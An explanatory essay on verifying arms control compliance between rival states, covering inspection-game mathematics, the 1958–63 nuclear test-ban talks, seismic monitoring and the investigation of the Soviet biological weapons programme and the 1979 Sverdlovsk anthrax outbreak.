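# Verifying Compliance Between Rival States That May Both Cooperate and Cheat

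## What verification must do when the inspected state may cheat

Arms control verification is how the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are keeping it. *Verification*, a 1985 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces how it grew in the treaties of the preceding decades, from little more than a duty to consult to data exchanges, foreign observers and inspections on each other's soil. Researchers now ask whether something similar could work for artificial intelligence (AI), so that the United States and China, for example, could each check that the other was not building a banned kind of system.

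A state under inspection usually has competing aims. It gains from being believed, because the other side will hold back its own weapons only while it believes the state is complying. It may also gain from undetected cheating. And it has secrets unrelated to the agreement that it wants to protect, such as the position of an air-defence site or a production method that a company spent years developing. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes the same reluctance to reveal secrets in the AI industry, where states fear that rivals will exploit weaknesses in their industrial and military systems, and companies fear losing the ideas that keep them ahead.

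These motives can all produce the same behaviour. Suppose inspectors ask to enter a building. The host makes them wait four days, closes one floor to them and hands over a production file with two months missing. A cheating state might do this to move equipment out and destroy the records. A compliant state might do the same because it runs a codebreaking office on the closed floor and its clerks lost the papers. Its reluctance may be rational, since access that proves compliance can also show an enemy what to bomb. Delay and refusal are evidence of cheating only to the extent that guilty states use them more often than innocent ones, and nobody has good figures on how often either does.

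Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, sorts inspected states into three types. A complier would keep the treaty even if nobody were watching, a violator will break it regardless of the available checks, and a deterrable state would like to cheat but refrains if the risk is high enough. The inspecting state must choose its methods without knowing which type it faces, and a method that helps against one type can do harm with another. SIPRI warns that a system designed to catch every possible violation accumulates suspicions and so undermines the confidence that verification is also supposed to build.

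### Declarations, inspections and errors

Monitoring means collecting data, for example by reading another state's scientific journals or photographing its bases from orbit. Verification is the whole process of judgement, which SIPRI breaks into stages. After monitoring, specialists process and analyse the data and try to identify whether an event was a violation. Officials then evaluate how much the event matters, which is largely political work. People agree much more readily on what a photograph shows than on what it means.

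Under an imaginary treaty that limits each side to 400 missiles, each government would start by formally declaring what it holds, say 400 missiles at ten bases. Correctness means that those ten bases hold what the state listed, and completeness means that there is no eleventh base. Correctness is easier to check because the declaration lists where the bases are. To check completeness, inspectors have to search places that aren't on the list. The Soviet Union built a missile-tracking radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. According to *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, American intelligence missed the work for about 18 months because it did not know to look there.

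A state can do part of the searching from outside with national technical means, which are the satellites, seismometers and other sensors it operates without the other side's cooperation. Since the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which limited American and Soviet strategic weapons, many treaties have forbidden the parties to interfere with these sensors or deliberately conceal things from them. On-site inspection requires the host to let inspectors in, and SIPRI treats it as an axiom that no state will knowingly allow foreigners to discover a violation on its territory. Managed access is a compromise that lets the host cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route to protect irrelevant secrets, provided the inspectors can still answer the question they came with.

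Breakout is a move, secret or open, from compliance to a militarily useful violation. The response window is the time between detecting that move and the point at which a response no longer helps. If breakout takes twelve months and a rival needs six months to prepare a response, detection in the fourth month leaves a window of eight months, which is enough, but detection in the ninth month leaves only three, which is too short.

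An inspecting state can miss a violation or raise a false alarm about a compliant state. With a given set of sensors, it can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. SIPRI gives the example of SALT II, which forbade increasing a missile's throw-weight (the load it can carry) by more than 5 per cent. Available methods may have been able to establish a change that small with only about 50 per cent confidence. An analyst who reported every apparent excess would accuse many innocent missile designers, but waiting for certainty would mean missing real violations.

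A detection rate tells little without the false alarm rate. In 1979 the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, described a scale on which "high confidence" meant a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detecting a violation. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, points out that an inspector could score 100 per cent on that scale by declaring a violation every time, however weak the evidence. The false alarm rate would then also be 100 per cent, and the treaty would collapse.

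### When cheating pays

Detection does not have to be certain in order to deter. Give compliance a value of zero to the inspected state. Let undetected cheating bring a gain G, let caught cheating bring a loss L, and let p be the probability of detection. The expected value of cheating is then

(1 − p)G − pL.

Cheating does not pay when this is zero or less, which happens when

p ≥ G/(G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 30, the detection probability p must be at least 0.25. At p = 0.25, a three-in-four chance of gaining 10 balances a one-in-four chance of losing 30. A monitoring system that would miss three out of four violations can therefore stop this state from attempting one. If L rises to 90, a detection probability of 0.10 is enough.

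The calculation assumes that inspectors never accuse the innocent. Weissenberger's model, from which the simple condition follows as a special case, drops that assumption. Let f be the probability of a false alarm against a compliant state and C the cost to that state of a wrongful accusation. Compliance is now worth −fC instead of zero, and the condition becomes

p ≥ (G + fC)/(G + L).

If C is also 30, the required detection probability rises from 0.25 to 0.325 when f is 0.10, and to 0.625 when f is 0.50. A state that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to comply, so an inspecting state that accuses more freely can deter less cheating.

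Deterrence also depends on the chance of detection on the route the cheater would actually choose. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a statistical test in which the party under test can manipulate the data. This differs from quality control in a factory, where defects arise regardless of which part of the line is inspected. A system that covers 90 per cent of a country's sites offers little deterrence if the government knows which 10 per cent it leaves out. The inspecting state may also have only a limited number of inspections, and then has to decide when to use them.

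Time can replace probability in the formula. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger 2020) models a violator that will certainly be caught eventually but profits until then. If it gains d per month and loses b on discovery, it complies when the expected time to detection is shorter than b/d. For example, if it gains 2 a month and would lose 30, the expected time to detection must be under 15 months. Avenhaus and Krieger admit that in many applications analysts can estimate such payoffs only very roughly, or not at all. This is a weakness, though a smaller one than it looks, because both conditions depend only on the ratio of loss to gain. A government may have a fair idea whether its rival has three times as much to lose as to gain, even if it cannot put a figure on either.

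### After detection, what?

Inspectors can raise p, but the loss L depends on what governments do after the inspectors report, and nothing in the formula implies that governments will act. In a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will probably not deter a violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He presented the problem to a wider public in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961).

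Let q be the probability that a penalty follows detection, and suppose that an exposed cheater who escapes the penalty keeps the whole gain. The condition becomes pq ≥ G/(G + L). With G = 10 and L = 30 again, a system that detects 80 per cent of violations deters cheating only if a penalty follows detection at least 31 per cent of the time. If q is zero, even perfect detection does not deter cheating.

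The kind of penalty matters as much as its likelihood. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) recounts Iklé's distinction between restorative measures, which return the military balance to where it would have stood without the treaty, and punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off. Iklé summed up the cheater's view of restorative measures as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the formula, a purely restorative response sets L at zero, so G/(G + L) equals 1. Detection would then have to be certain to deter cheating, because a violator who is caught loses nothing and any chance of escaping notice makes the attempt worthwhile.

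Government responses to a violation can range from inaction and accommodation through diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions to military action, according to a list that the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) drew up for the study of past violations. But Iklé saw that a state that punishes a violator must itself spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. The injured state may also not want to endanger its other policies over a violation that has already happened, and he thought that people around the world forget violations quickly.

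Forty years later, Roberts found that the available tools had much improved but the problem had hardly changed. He saw few cases in which outsiders had restored a violator's compliance without a change of regime. Treaties with many members add another difficulty, because cheating by one state may threaten only its neighbours. Middle Eastern parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violation, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

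### What a positive finding is worth

Before anyone can decide on a penalty, someone has to decide how far to trust the finding. Suppose that in 5 per cent of cases a state is cheating, that the monitoring system detects 80 per cent of violations, and that it raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases where the state complies. In a thousand such cases the results would be:

| | State is cheating | State is complying | Total |
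|---|---|---|---|
| Positive finding | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No finding | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 positive findings only 40 are true, or about 30 per cent. The detection rate of 80 per cent is the probability of a finding given cheating. A government needs the reverse, the probability of cheating given a finding, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(cheating | finding) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30.

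The finding is still useful because it raises the probability of cheating sixfold. Finding nothing lowers that probability from 5 per cent to a little over 1 per cent.

An official who thought beforehand that the rival was as likely to cheat as not would be 89 per cent sure of a violation after the same finding. O'Neill concludes that both officials can be reasoning correctly, and that more argument about the sensor data will not bring them to agree, because they started with different views of how likely the rival was to cheat. Something like this may have happened over SALT. SIPRI notes that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent Soviet compliance and that the Reagan administration rejected the agreements on the same evidence.

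A second finding from an independent system with the same error rates would raise the probability from 30 to about 77 per cent. It would add much less if one innocent cause could produce both findings. In the earlier example, a single codebreaking office explains both the closed floor and the delayed entry, so they should not be counted as two independent pieces of evidence.

The inspected state also knows about the monitoring and adjusts to it. O'Neill compares two imaginary systems in a game where each side anticipates the other. The first detects 30 per cent of violations and has a 20 per cent false alarm rate; the second detects 76 per cent and has a 10 per cent false alarm rate. Under the first system, the inspected state cheats 53 per cent of the time, and a positive finding leaves the observer 63 per cent sure of a violation. Under the second, it cheats only 12 per cent of the time,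 and a positive finding leaves the observer 50 per cent sure. The better system leaves more doubt after an alarm because it has already deterred most of the cheating. O'Neill was responding to Reagan officials who wanted verification to yield as little ambiguity as possible. His numbers are only an illustration, but they show that doubt after an alarm is a poor measure of a system's quality.

Whether to accuse then depends on how much harm each mistake would do. At a 30 per cent probability of cheating, an accusation makes sense if a missed violation would do more than about 2.4 times the harm of a false charge. It is often sensible to ask the other state first. The SALT parties had a Standing Consultative Commission for such questions, and SIPRI wanted them to exhaust it before anyone made a public charge. Dewey replied that the United States had taken Soviet violations to the commission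 with minimal results.

### Any violation, or only those that matter in time

How good verification has to be depends on what it must catch, and American administrations have set two standards. By O'Neill's account, the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations asked for a timely response to any militarily significant cheating. President Reagan asked for more. In his February 1985 report to Congress, he called "strict compliance with all provisions" fundamental and said that his administration would accept nothing less. Dewey describes a matching change in terms, from "adequate" verification in the 1970s to "effective" verification, which gave more weight to on-site inspection.

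The case for the stricter standard holds even if small violations are harmless in themselves. A deliberate breach is evidence about the government that ordered it, and Iklé thought that a violation ought to dispel doubts about the violator's intentions. A violation's significance is also hard to judge early. Dewey feared that Moscow might hide an advantage until it chose to reveal it in a crisis, and he argued that many small uncertainties about Soviet forces added up to a serious military risk. Officials who negotiated a treaty and want it to last can nearly always find a reason to call the latest breach insignificant.

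By contrast, SIPRI concluded from almost forty years of experience that only the standard of military significance could keep a verification system working. Two superpowers with thousands of warheads each had little to fear from a few more on the other side. Trying to catch every small breach also means flagging more innocent events, and the table above shows that false alarms soon outnumber real violations when violations are rare. SIPRI thought it virtually impossible for either superpower to seek a significant advantage by cheating without a high risk of discovery.

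Dewey's evidence supports the strict standard less than he supposed. His two main examples are the Krasnoyarsk radar and the SS-25, a mobile missile that he counted as a breach of SALT II. American intelligence found both. His complaint is about q, since he objects that Moscow faced almost no political or military consequences afterwards. Better detection would not have changed that.

The significance standard also has a gap, because it works best where arsenals are already large and change slowly. Forty hidden warheads add little to an arsenal of ten thousand, but they matter a great deal where there are supposed to be none. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) therefore counts, as one test of an "effectively verifiable" treaty, whether the other parties have remedies that can reverse the damage in time. It also warns that inspections with almost no chance of finding anything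 may be worse than none, because they persuade people that the threat has gone. Inspectors can ignore a good deal and still give warning if breakout takes years, but if it takes weeks, they have to catch the preparations, which are small and easy to explain away. The significance standard then becomes nearly as demanding as the strict one.

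## The nuclear test-ban talks of 1958–1963: how many inspections are enough

In October 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks in Geneva on a treaty to end all nuclear tests. A test in the atmosphere, in space or under water gives off radiation, light or sound that a rival can detect from far away. An underground test may give a distant observer only a tremor, and earthquakes cause thousands of similar tremors every year. By early 1963 the superpowers had narrowed much of their disagreement about those tremors to how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three, and Washington asked for seven.

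### Telling a test from an earthquake

An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every seismometer should be a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, so some seismometers first record a push and others a pull. Earthquakes also tend to send stronger waves along the Earth's surface than explosions that produce equally strong waves through its interior, and many earthquakes start deeper than anyone could place a bomb.

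These signs work well for large events. With a small event, background noise can hide the first movement, the surface waves may be too faint to measure at a distance, and without a station nearby the estimated depth can be badly wrong. Earthquakes also become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so verifying a treaty that covers smaller tests means dealing with many more suspicious earthquakes.

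Estimates of how hard it would be to identify nuclear tests changed during the talks. In the summer of 1958 scientists from both sides thought that a network of about 180 stations, helped by some inspections, could identify tests down to about five kilotons (the force of 5,000 tonnes of TNT). American underground tests that autumn gave weaker signals than the scientists had expected, which meant that a test of a given size could be confused with more earthquakes. In 1962 results from Vela, an American research programme on detecting tests, brought the estimated difficulty back down, and the United States began to ask for fewer inspections.

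Detecting a tremor is easier than identifying it, and the two tasks need stations in different places. Khrushchev suggested three sites in the Soviet Union for unmanned seismic stations. Kennedy objected in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that all three lay outside the main earthquake zones. Stations there would help detect tremors but do little to show which ones were earthquakes. Kennedy wanted several stations in the earthquake areas near Kamchatka and Tashkent. He also wanted outside observers to visit with portable seismometers, presumably to check the fixed instruments against their own. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations.

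### Three or seven

On-site inspections were meant for events that the instruments could not identify. A team that reached the right spot could look for drilling equipment, disturbed ground and, above all, the radioactive products of a nuclear explosion, which earthquakes do not produce.

Khrushchev feared that inspectors would spy on the way to inspection sites. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable security measure during the journey, provided that the inspectors could confirm where they were and move freely within a limited area. This was an early form of managed access. Khrushchev also wanted to confine inspections to earthquake zones, but Kennedy objected that an unidentified tremor in a region without earthquakes would be highly suspicious. He conceded that such a tremor might happen beside a sensitive defence installation. He had no solution to that problem but believed the two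 sides could find one.

The dispute over numbers began partly as a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet deputy minister that two to four inspections a year might be enough. Dean told Kennedy that he had mentioned only eight to ten, down from the 12 to 20 the United States had previously insisted on. Khrushchev may have thought he was meeting the American figure, while Kennedy thought he was only repeating an old Soviet offer. In January 1963 Khrushchev wrote that he still considered inspection unnecessary and had agreed to two or three a year only to get a treaty, so his figure was a political concession unrelated to the number of tremors that would need explaining.

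By April the Western demand had fallen to seven inspections. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the remaining difference "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), also describes a dispute about what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number and leave the procedures for later, while the Western leaders wanted to settle most of the procedures first, understandably, because seven inspections would reveal little if the host could decide where the inspectors dug.

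Kennedy and Macmillan also took up an idea from the neutral states at Geneva, a single inspection quota covering several years. According to a newspaper report that month, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, the offer was believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, slightly more than four a year. Khrushchev had meanwhile hinted that he might withdraw even his own offer.

In August the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests, the one kind that seemed to need inspections, and the two superpowers later carried out more than a thousand of them.

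An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, treats the Soviet figure of three inspections and the American figure of seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. That is clearly right about the Soviet figure and mostly right about the American one. The American demand fell as seismology improved, but no measurement could have shown that seven inspections were enough and six too few.

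### Dresher's inspection game

While the talks were still going on, Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, set out a way to calculate what a government could get from three inspections, or from seven, against a rival that knew the quota and planned around it. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) gives seismic events under a test ban as one of its examples. Test-ban inspection was the main subject of such work until about 1968, according to *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996).

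Suppose that n ambiguous events will occur and that the inspector may inspect m of them. At each event, the inspected state chooses whether to comply or carry out a forbidden test, and the inspector simultaneously chooses whether to inspect. The state will violate at most once. It sees each inspection, so it knows how many are left. An inspection always exposes a violation at that event. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none. The state's score is the negative of the inspector's.

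The smallest interesting case has two events and one inspection. If the inspector uses the inspection on the first event and the state complies there, the state can violate safely at the second, which costs the inspector 1. If the inspector saves the inspection and the state complies, the state will face certain inspection at the second event, so it complies again and the score is 0. The inspector's scores, according to what each side does at the first event, are:

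| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −1 | +1 |
| Do not inspect | 0 | −1 |

A predictable inspector loses. One who always inspects the first event invites a violation at the second, and one who never does so invites a violation at the first. So let the inspector inspect the first event with probability p. If the state complies there, the inspector expects −p. If it violates, the inspector expects p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The inspector does best where the two are equal, because the state then cannot gain by picking one course over the other:

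−p = 2p − 1, so p = 1/3.

The value of the game to the inspector is therefore −1/3. A similar calculation shows that the state should violate at the first event with probability 1/3. When both sides play this way, the inspector catches a violation with probability 1/9 and misses one with probability 4/9, and the state complies throughout with probability 4/9.

For larger numbers Dresher proved a general formula, which von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, derives again as a special case of his own. With C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i things from n, the value is

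V(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)].

With n = 2 and m = 1 this gives −1/(1 + 2), as before. For a hypothetical year with 20 ambiguous events, three inspections give −969/1,351, or about −0.72, and seven give about −0.37. With no inspections the value would be −1, so three inspections remove a little over a quarter of what the state could gain by cheating, and seven remove nearly two-thirds.

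The number of ambiguous events matters as much as the number of inspections:

| Ambiguous events | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.48 | −0.04 |
| 20 | −0.72 | −0.37 |
| 40 | −0.85 | −0.66 |

If better seismometers cut the number of ambiguous events from 20 to 10, three inspections can cover a larger share of them than five could before. So when Kennedy argued about where to put the seismic stations, he was also arguing about how many inspections he needed.

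How well inspections deter cheating also depends on the penalty. Dresher made the state's loss when caught equal to its gain when it escapes. Von Stengel lets the loss be b times the gain, which multiplies each term C(n, i) in the formula by b to the power m − i. If b is 9, the state's expected gain over 20 events falls to about 0.19 with three inspections and to almost nothing with seven. Khrushchev's three inspections would then have deterred cheating better than Kennedy's seven do under Dresher's payoffs.

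The game also gives a reason to take the neutral states' suggestion seriously. Under an annual quota, a state knows after the year's last inspection that it can test safely until January. A single quota covering several years may not run out for a long time.

### Announcing the odds in advance

In Dresher's game, the inspected state always gains from an undetected test and places no value on the treaty itself. Kennedy and Khrushchev, however, may both have preferred a treaty that both sides kept. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a textbook on verification, raises this objection to all such games. In practice, inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases and both sides want to avoid false alarms, so one side's loss is not always the other's gain.

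In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler changed the game in two ways. He counted a caught violation as a loss for the inspector as well, because it means the treaty has failed, and he let the inspector announce the odds of an inspection in advance and commit to them. This is called inspector leadership, and Avenhaus and colleagues consider it a natural fit for inspection problems. Only the inspector can lead this way, because a state that has promised to comply can hardly announce the odds that it will cheat.

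The two-event case shows how much difference the announcement makes. Suppose a caught violation now lowers the inspector's score by 0.5, half as much as a missed one, and the state's payoffs are unchanged. Without an announcement, the inspector still inspects the first event with probability 1/3, but the state now violates there with probability 2/3. The probability of a violation at one of the two events is 7/9, and the inspector's expected score is −0.67.

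The state's choice changes if the inspector announces the probability p and is bound by it, but the state must act before learning the result of the draw. If the state complies at the first event, it expects a gain of p, the chance that the inspection will be used up and it can violate safely at the second. If it violates at once, it expects (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Compliance is better whenever p is even slightly above 1/3. The state therefore complies at the first event and violates at the second only if the inspection has already been used, which happens about one time in three. The inspector's expected score improves from −0.67 to −0.33, although the odds of inspection have hardly changed.

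The improvement comes from the commitment. If the inspector were free to choose and sure that the state would comply at the first event, he would save the inspection for the second. The state would foresee this and violate at the first. A binding draw prevents this by taking the choice away from the inspector. Von Stengel proves that with such a commitment, for any number of events, the state complies as long as inspections remain and violates once they have run out. Commitment therefore makes a small quota more effective but does not replace a larger one.

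Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, extends the idea to inspectors who make mistakes. Under a test ban, for example, the inspector might announce how suspicious a tremor has to look before it counts as a test, which determines how many false alarms to accept. In his model, steady compliance cannot last if the inspector is free to stop checking. If the state always complied, checks would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would stop checking and the state could then cheat. Avenhaus shows that the state does comply if the inspector is committed to checking, announces the rule, and sets the false alarm rate at which cheating just stops being worthwhile.

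All this depends on the state believing the announcement. Von Stengel describes a roulette wheel, or some other device whose odds both sides can verify, and suggests that a treaty could fix the overall frequency of inspections and make the draw public. That would have been hard to accept in 1963. In the game all ambiguous events look alike, but a president with seven inspections would have wanted to keep them for the tremors that looked most like bombs, and it would have been odd to use one on a probable earthquake because it was picked at random. A draw weighted towards the most suspicious tremors might have met most of that objection. The harder problem is that a government has to stick to the draw after its intelligence service tells it to look somewhere else.

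### Monitoring since 1963

Seismologists have since solved much of the problem that divided Kennedy and Khrushchev. During the 1960s they learned to separate most explosions from most earthquakes by comparing the strength of surface waves with that of waves through the Earth's interior. Later they found differences in high-frequency waves that can be used to identify much smaller events if there are stations within about a thousand kilometres. Both methods reduced the number of suspicious events, which is n in Dresher's model.

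The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground. Its monitoring network is designed to have 337 facilities, about half of them seismic stations. The rest detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, or collect and analyse radioactive particles and gases. International and American sensors detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was probably smaller than one kiloton.

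The treaty also drops the annual quota. Any party may ask for an inspection, which goes ahead if 30 of the 51 members of the executive council vote for it. Negotiators no longer have to agree on an arbitrary number, such as three or seven a year, but each inspection becomes a diplomatic contest over votes. The organisation preparing for the treaty practises for such inspections. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were taking part in a field exercise in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

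None of those experts can yet make a real inspection under the treaty, because it is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. SIPRI noted in 1985 that solutions to technical problems in verification last, while political progress can be reversed almost overnight.

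The technical argument has moved to very small tests. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but every monitoring network has a size below which it cannot reliably identify them. A state can also make a test look smaller by decoupling it, or setting it off inside a large underground cavity. The explosion then presses less hard on the rock, so less of its energy passes into seismic waves. In a 1966 American experiment in a salt cavity, the signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt. With that reduction, a one-kiloton test would look like about 14 tonnes of explosive, within the range of ordinary mine blasts.

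Early in 2026 the United States accused China of a secret decoupled test in June 2020. China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and said Washington was inventing excuses to resume its own testing (Reuters, *US says it conducted experiment*, 2026). President Trump has also accused Russia of testing, which Russia denies. *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, a study by Rombach and Wirth for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, treats the accusation against China as unconfirmed.

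An inspection now would probably not settle the matter even if China allowed one. The radioactive gases that inspectors look for decay within weeks or months, so after six years inspectors would have to find the cavity and drill into it. Whether a test that small would matter depends on whether the goal is to catch every violation or only the militarily significant ones.

On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to learn how to recognise decoupled explosions. It will use the data to check its models and refine its detection algorithms, which should make it possible to detect smaller hidden tests. But there are also many more earthquakes and mine blasts at those smaller sizes, so analysts will have new ambiguous events to explain, which will offset part of the gain.

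## The Soviet biological weapons programme: a violation hidden for two decades

Unlike a nuclear test, which shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres, a tank of growing bacteria gives off no signal that a foreign sensor can detect. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention nevertheless banned biological weapons without providing for any inspections. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a CBW Events bulletin on the treaty's meetings, explains the underlying "general purpose criterion", under which everything relevant to the treaty is forbidden unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose and in suitable amounts. The rule therefore covers germs that nobody has discovered yet. It also makes compliance depend largely on intention, so the same flask of anthrax can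 be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another.

A party that suspected another could ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Moscow signed the treaty in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. It had worked on biological weapons since 1928, according to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, and it expanded the work after signing. In the early 1970s the government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed vaccines and other medicines, as some of them did. A small directorate of the General Staff ran the military side. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had ten 20,000-litre tanks for growing anthrax.

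President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. Kanatjan Alibekov, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying. They were wrong, but the treaty gave them no way to check.

### The tainted-meat story

In April and May 1979 dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of the Urals. Reports reached the Western press early in 1980, and American agencies blamed spores from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. Later that year Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals reported instead that anthrax had broken out among livestock south of the city, and that people had caught it by handling sick animals or eating their meat.

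The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson repeatedly asked for independent scientists to be let in. In 1986 he was invited to Moscow to meet four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak, and in 1988 two of them came to the United States to present their case. According to *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), they reported 96 cases between 4 April and 18 May. They said that 79 patients had intestinal anthrax, of whom 64 died, and that the other 17 had skin infections and survived. Meselson and three of his later co-authors found this account plausible but thought it needed more evidence from autopsies and from the pattern of infection.

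Those who blamed contaminated meat had fair reasons. Anthrax had been present among animals in the region since before the 1917 revolution, and it had killed sheep and cattle that April. City officials also acted as if meat were the source, putting up posters against eating uninspected meat and confiscating and burning meat at checkpoints on the roads from the south. The timing seemed to fit too. What little doctors knew about inhaled anthrax suggested that people fell ill within two to six days, so a single leak should have caused one short burst of cases. Instead, cases continued for six weeks, as they might if contaminated meat were still circulating.

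Most of the Soviet account was true, but officials had lied about how the victims had caught the disease. Their figure of 64 deaths was close to the 66 that Meselson's team later documented, and their dates were nearly right. Livestock deaths were to be expected whether people had eaten infected meat or a cloud of spores had drifted over both the city and the farms, so the dead animals could not show which had happened. Hospital and public health records might have done so, but the KGB had confiscated them.

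### Mapping the victims

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the team worked in the city in June 1992 and August 1993 to reconstruct the missing records. An official Russian list, drawn up from KGB files to compensate families, named 68 of the dead. The researchers compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and nine survivors or their families, mainly to learn where each patient had been before falling ill. From these sources they identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

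They had both a home and a work address for 66 of the 77 (by coincidence, the same as the number of deaths). They mapped each person's probable daytime location during the week of 2 April, using workplaces for day workers and homes for pensioners, night workers and people on holiday. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three of the other nine people lived in the strip, so 60 of the 66 either lived there or had probably been there in the daytime.

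Five men who lived and worked outside the strip helped to date the release. All had attended reservist classes at an army base inside it, and the classes had begun on the morning of Monday 2 April. The first patient fell ill on 4 April, so the release probably happened between those dates. Airport weather records showed a wind blowing along the strip for most of that Monday. During the rest of April, fewer than 2 per cent of the readings showed a wind from that direction. The six villages that had lost animals lay on the same line, as far as 50 kilometres downwind.

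Contaminated meat does not explain why the victims' workplaces lined up with Monday's wind. The placing rule is somewhat flexible, and moving three people from their workplaces to their homes added them to the strip, but without them the strip still holds 86 per cent of the cases. Separately, Russian pathologists who had carried out the autopsies published evidence that the dead had inhaled the spores. Inhalation could also explain why people kept falling ill for six weeks. In experiments on monkeys, spores had stayed alive in the lungs for many weeks, and some animals had fallen ill only after about 90 days.

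A Russian official objected that a leak at Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close by than further away. The team replied that a cloud widens as it travels. They calculated that between 300 metres and three kilometres, the dose along the cloud's centre line fell by a factor of 40, but the total dose across its width fell by only a factor of four. They could not explain why no victim was younger than 24.

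Meselson and colleagues had established the source, the route and the day, but not that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been developing a better vaccine, which the treaty allows, and denied knowing of any leak. The researchers estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, too little to prove that anyone was filling weapons. Evidence of what the facility was for had to come from someone inside the programme.

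### Defectors, an admission and visits

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a large programme to turn plague and other diseases into weapons behind a civilian front. Britain and the United States now had testimony about the programme's purpose, but they raised it only in private with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whose cooperation they wanted on many other issues. Iklé had predicted in 1961 that governments would hesitate in this way.

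In January 1991 Gorbachev's government let British and American experts into four Biopreparat sites. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the visitors found a steel test chamber with dented walls and suspected that someone had set off explosives in it to spread germs. Their hosts said that workmen had made the dents with hammers while fitting a door. In December a Soviet team that included Alibekov toured American sites. He later wrote that the visit convinced him the American programme was over, but that officials in Moscow wanted a report saying the opposite.

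Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, acknowledged the programme early in 1992 as president of Russia, and in April he banned further work on it. In May a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause" of the epidemic. But according to Meselson and colleagues, the chairman of the committee Yeltsin had created to oversee disarmament soon expressed doubt that the infection had come from the military site. Alibekov, who left for the United States that year, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

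In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on what became known as the trilateral process. Each side could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, take samples and interview staff, provided commercial secrets were protected. Visits to military sites were to follow once the three had negotiated rules for them. British and American teams went to former Biopreparat plants in 1993 and early 1994, and the Russians then visited three sites in the United States and one in Britain.

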